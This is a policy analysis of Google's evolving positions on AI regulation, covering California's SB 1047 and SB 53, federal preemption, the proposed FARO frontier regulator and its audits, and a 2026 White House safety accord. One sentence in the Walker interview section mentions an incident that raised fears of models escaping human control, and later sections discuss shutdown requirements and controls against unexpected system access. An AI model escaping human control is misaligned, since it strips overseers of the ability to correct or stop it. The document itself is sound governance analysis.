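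- **Prison.** Developers who knowingly lied in their safety documents could have faced prosecution for perjury. Wiener had insisted that honest mistakes would send nobody to prison, but he removed the criminal penalty anyway and left civil liability in place.
- **Shutdown.** The final text made clear that a developer needed to be able to shut down only models under its control.
- **A new agency.** Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and kept a smaller expert board.
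- **Lawsuits before harm.** The attorney general could no longer sue over careless safety practices alone, and would have to wait until critical harm was imminent or had happened.

Brookings considered the last change the most significant and thought it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. The change moved the bill somewhat closer to what Google wanted, because the state would now act mostly when harm occurred, but developers still had duties that began before release. In a 6 September letter asking Newsom for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to "unrealistic guarantees", although the amendments had already dealt with that complaint. Its objection to the rules for computing clusters was stronger, because those rules remained.

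Anthropic decided that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Google did not change its position. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, counted it among the companies that still disliked the bill. But about 120 current and former employees of AI companies, including researchers from Google DeepMind, backed the bill in a statement reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

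Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous twenty years combined, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). That money also paid for fighting a browser privacy bill and a proposal to make technology companies fund local news, so the total is a poor measure of the effort against SB 1047.

### The veto

Both houses passed the final bill by wide margins at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, he called it "well-intentioned" but objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also worried that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a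 false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Google thanked Newsom "for helping California continue to lead in building responsible AI tools". It said it looked forward to working with his AI initiative and the federal government on unspecified "appropriate safeguards".

Newsom's emphasis on how a system is used is close to Google's and has the same weakness, because it suits hiring or lending better than the disasters SB 1047 addressed. His point about smaller models is stronger, but it supports a broader law, which Google had not requested. It is also unclear whether Google changed his mind, because OpenAI, Meta, venture capitalists and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill too.

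### How SB 53 differs

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener used its work in drafting SB 53. The new bill mostly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing about catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
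| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish in redacted form | Write, follow and publish |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | No such duty |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum first penalty, if computing power cost $200 million | $20 million | $1 million |

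The safety plan required by SB 53, often called a frontier framework, describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Google would have had little trouble with this requirement. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said Google DeepMind was among the developers already taking an approach similar to its own.

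### Did Google oppose SB 53?

In September 2025, The Markup found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had publicly stated a position on only one, about online age verification. Google had therefore taken no public position on SB 53 when the legislature finished its work, although some accounts list it among the bill's opponents.

Google's trade associations were more open about their positions. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late changes to the text. Google had reported paying the California Chamber almost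 $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 for lobbying that year, but these payments were not tied to any particular bill.

Google's silence on SB 53 does not mean it was neutral. In April 2025 it emailed small-business owners asking them to sign a petition against AB 566, a bill requiring browsers to offer an automatic way to refuse the sharing of personal data. Google had taken no public position on AB 566, and the petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group that Google helps fund. The bill's author learned of the emails only when reporters asked him about them. No comparable evidence has emerged for SB 53. The record shows only that Google paid groups that opposed that bill or demanded changes to it.

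In its June 2026 white paper, Google wrote that it had supported state laws requiring frontier frameworks. It most likely meant SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The claim is hard to reconcile with Google's conduct before the vote on SB 53. Google may have supported the bill privately, or come to support it once it was law. Later support would be easy to understand, since Google already had its own framework and could use much the same document in both states.

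## What does Google now propose for the United States?

In March 2025, six months before California adopted SB 53, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier AI. In June 2026 it proposed a national regulator for frontier models. AI companies would fund the regulator, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google now accepts more duties for developers than it used to, but its plan leaves unclear whether anyone could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

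### What Google asked for in 2025

The Trump administration invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Google wrote in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s … Request for Information* (2025) that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do.

Google's main legal request was for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws that affect frontier models. It argued that a single national framework should cover these models because they bear on national security. The argument has some force, since states lack the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks. But the federal safety evaluations Google described were voluntary, and it proposed no binding tests to replace the state rules.

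Google wanted liability for each step in building or using an AI system to fall on whoever has the most control over that step. It also repeated that developers should not be liable for misuse by customers or end users. These rules can conflict if, for example, a developer skips a test that would have shown that its model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and a user then follows those instructions to cause harm. The developer would be liable under the first rule because it controlled the testing, but not under the second because the harm came from a user's misuse.

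On copyright, Google restated its 2024 position on fair use and similar exceptions. It said these exceptions would spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations without significantly affecting rights holders, a claim that many authors and publishers dispute.

Google wanted American diplomats to discourage foreign governments from placing "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. It proposed that a developer's home government test its model and that other countries accept the result. Google criticised the EU's disclosure rules in particular, four months before it agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

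### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, including those on hiring tools and chatbots. This was much broader than Google's written request, which had covered only frontier models and, separately, privacy. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework would preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

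By June 2026, Google had softened its language. Its white paper that month, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), mentions the company's support for some state initiatives and says only that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies and finds no explicit position on preemption in Google's paper. Google may have changed its mind, or it may expect a national regulator to make state rules redundant.

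### How FARO would work

The white paper divides AI into two groups. Existing law, with some additions, would cover widely deployed applications such as chatbots. Frontier models would come under a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO.

FARO would be a private body funded by the industry. Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise it. The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not specify the proportions.

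A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, which at first could mean any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. FARO or NIST would promptly replace this threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level assistance in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Each member would publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 already requires. The framework would define levels of risk with matching safeguards, protect unreleased models against theft and tampering, and include a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. It would also hire independent auditors once a year to check whether it had followed the framework.

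These duties fall on the developer, and some apply before release. In that respect Google has moved far from its 2020s recommendations that deployers do the risk assessments. It has also moved away from Walker's 2024 principle that AI needs no department of its own, although FARO would be a private organisation.

### One model from framework to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in January and wants to release it in March. Its annual audit falls in October.

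| Stage | What the company does | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Before January: framework | Publishes its risk levels and safeguards | The company, which sets its own limits |
| January: testing | Tests the model for dangerous capabilities | The company, if the model exceeds those limits |
| February: early access | Lets the government examine the model if it advances the state of the art in a sensitive field | Google mentions no government power to refuse |
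| March: attestation | Tells FARO that it followed the framework and tested properly | Possibly FARO, but Google does not explain what happens if FARO disagrees |
| October: audit | Has an auditor check whether it followed the framework | Nobody, because the model is already in use |

The early access in February would follow an executive order that Trump signed that June. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order calls on the government to work "collaboratively" with companies on security while reducing burdensome regulation.

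Suppose the auditor discovers in October that the company skipped a biological weapons test that its framework required. The company could correct the problem, or present a plan to do so, before the auditor finalised the report. The report would then go confidentially to FARO, by which time the public would have been using the model for seven months.

The main limit of a procedural audit is that it measures a company against its own promises. If the company's framework had never required a particular test, the auditor would not fault the company for skipping it. Google accepts that audits should eventually go further. Once FARO has adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits, in which the auditor would judge the model itself. If companies had to pass such an audit before release, FARO would have a real means of stopping a dangerous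 model, but Google did not specify when the audits would take place.

Pielemeier and colleagues read the scheme as relying on certification by the developer and giving the government no discretionary power to block a release. They contrast it with Anthropic's proposal for an agency that could test frontier models and block any that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

### Voluntary or binding?

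The white paper proposes an organisation modelled on private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But when Walker (2026) announced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, he wrote that the new organisation could verify "independent, voluntary audits".

The paper's examples do not settle the matter, because their powers differ greatly. Google's executives most often mention the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for these firms, examines their conduct and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google also lists the American Medical Association, but doctors can practise without joining it because state boards issue their licences. A FARO like FINRA could force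 a company out of the frontier business, but a company could leave one like the medical association and keep operating.

Google might intend the audits to be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed such a sequence in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. Developers would initially choose whether to share models with a standards body, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger were serious enough.

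Hassabis's version clearly allows for a release to be stopped, and it would apply to foreign and openly released models too. It is therefore considerably stronger than the white paper Google had published three weeks earlier. Hassabis signed the essay as head of Google DeepMind, but it remains uncertain whether Google would accept a compulsory pass as company policy.

### Does the FINRA comparison hold?

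The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, considers a FINRA-style body a reasonable answer to a real problem. But it identifies several ways regulating AI differs from regulating brokers.

One problem is measuring safety. A financial examiner can check whether a client's money is in the right account, but nobody has an equally settled method for establishing that a model is safe, and a certificate may go out of date when the developer changes the model. Another problem is secrecy. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be a prime target for spies, and its test results could be sensitive for national security.

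Even in finance, where FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, critics worry that the public members can develop conflicts of interest. Google's paper does not promise such a majority. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another of the paper's examples, has stricter safeguards for independence. When Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, it gave the SEC the power to appoint all five members and reserved only two seats for accountants.

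### Walker's defence and the objections to it

Walker defended the plan in a July 2026 *Scaling Laws* interview with Frazier, shortly after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had raised fears of models escaping human control. He argued that a private body could update its standards faster than lawmakers could, since models advance every few months and a rule written into law may remain for years. He said such a body could also pay market salaries and so hire computer scientists who understand the newest systems. He added that FARO would complement tests by government agencies and national laboratories.

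The argument about pay is stronger than the one about speed, because federal salaries make it hard for the government to compete with AI companies for researchers. Speed alone does not require a private regulator, because Congress could let a public agency revise technical standards without a new law each time.

Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, asked whether FARO might become a "regulatory moat" that protects large companies from competition. Walker called this the right kind of question and said the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he named no specific safeguard. He also said that society has to decide how close to perfect AI systems must be, and called such decisions "democratic value choices". Who sits on FARO's board therefore matters more, because a board with many industry members could end up making those choices in practice.

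Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI governance at the University of Alabama, makes the most detailed case against the plan in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026). He accepts that regulators need technical expertise but objects that the companies would fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and help govern it. He wants a majority of board members to represent the public interest, funding that is required by law and administered independently, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies. His funding proposal would also answer Walker's point about salaries, because companies would still pay for the experts but could not threaten to withhold the money.

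He is also concerned that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator sometimes has to delay a product because the evidence is incomplete. If the regulator is also meant to get American models to market quickly, a company can argue that any delay helps China.

Google has a good reason to keep some audit findings secret, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but that does not justify keeping every audit report from the public. Gondwe suggests public summaries with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. Google's plan would also have companies contract with their own auditors, which gives auditors a commercial reason to avoid offending their clients. Anthropic's plan would instead assign assessors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

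### Rules for everyday AI

For widely deployed AI, Google still wants the government to regulate outputs under existing law, amended where necessary. But it also accepts some new federal duties, and the rules for children are the most specific. Chatbots would have to:

- remind users regularly that they are not human;
- filter out sexually explicit or romantic content;
- avoid encouraging emotional dependency;
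- do without game-like rewards that keep children using them;
- interrupt conversations about suicide or self-harm and direct the user to help.

Google also wants Congress to require watermarks or similar hidden marks in AI-generated media. In 2025 it asked the government only to support the development and use of such tools. Google would be well placed to comply, since it makes one of the leading watermarking systems, SynthID. Its position on copyright has barely changed, and it proposes that rights holders request the removal of outputs that copy their work.

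Gondwe mainly objects to the division between frontier and everyday AI, which treats cyberattacks and biological weapons as exceptional dangers that deserve a new institution, and most other harms as familiar ones that existing law can handle. He argues that existing law works best when there is a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution. Some harms from AI build up gradually and have none of these. For example, chatbots that summarise a local newspaper's reporting may take away its readers and advertising income without clearly copying any article.

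The retailer's hiring tool discussed earlier shows a similar gap. Discrimination law already applies to it, and Google favours human oversight of critical employment decisions. But the white paper, unlike the EU's AI Act, proposes no check on the tool before the retailer uses it. A rejected applicant would have to suspect the software and then find evidence against it.

Treating frontier models and everyday AI separately still makes sense when deciding who should regulate each, because experts on biological weapons are poorly placed to judge a newspaper's lost income or a hiring tool. Gondwe's criticism is more convincing against the assumption that everyday AI needs few new rules. Giving frontier models their own regulator does not justify that assumption.

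### From FARO to the White House accord

Hassabis's version of the idea quickly attracted support. Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he had heard "very positive" noises from the administration and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the White House was reviewing a similar plan by mid-July.

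That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the three companies then decided to set up a standards body themselves, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would certify auditors and set standards for testing and incident reports, but the coverage did not describe any enforcement powers. Google had used federal supervision to distinguish FARO from ordinary self-regulation, and the new body would not have it.

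On 29 September 2026 Google signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

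The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should, among other things, prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

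Google will therefore have an outside auditor before there is a FARO to receive the reports or set the standards. Members of Congress have proposed laws that could fill this gap, but the white paper endorsed no bill on frontier models. It supported federal legislation on other matters, such as faster permits for energy projects and protection against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. In the July interview, Walker said only that Congress and the administration were working on how to combine an industry body with federal testing.
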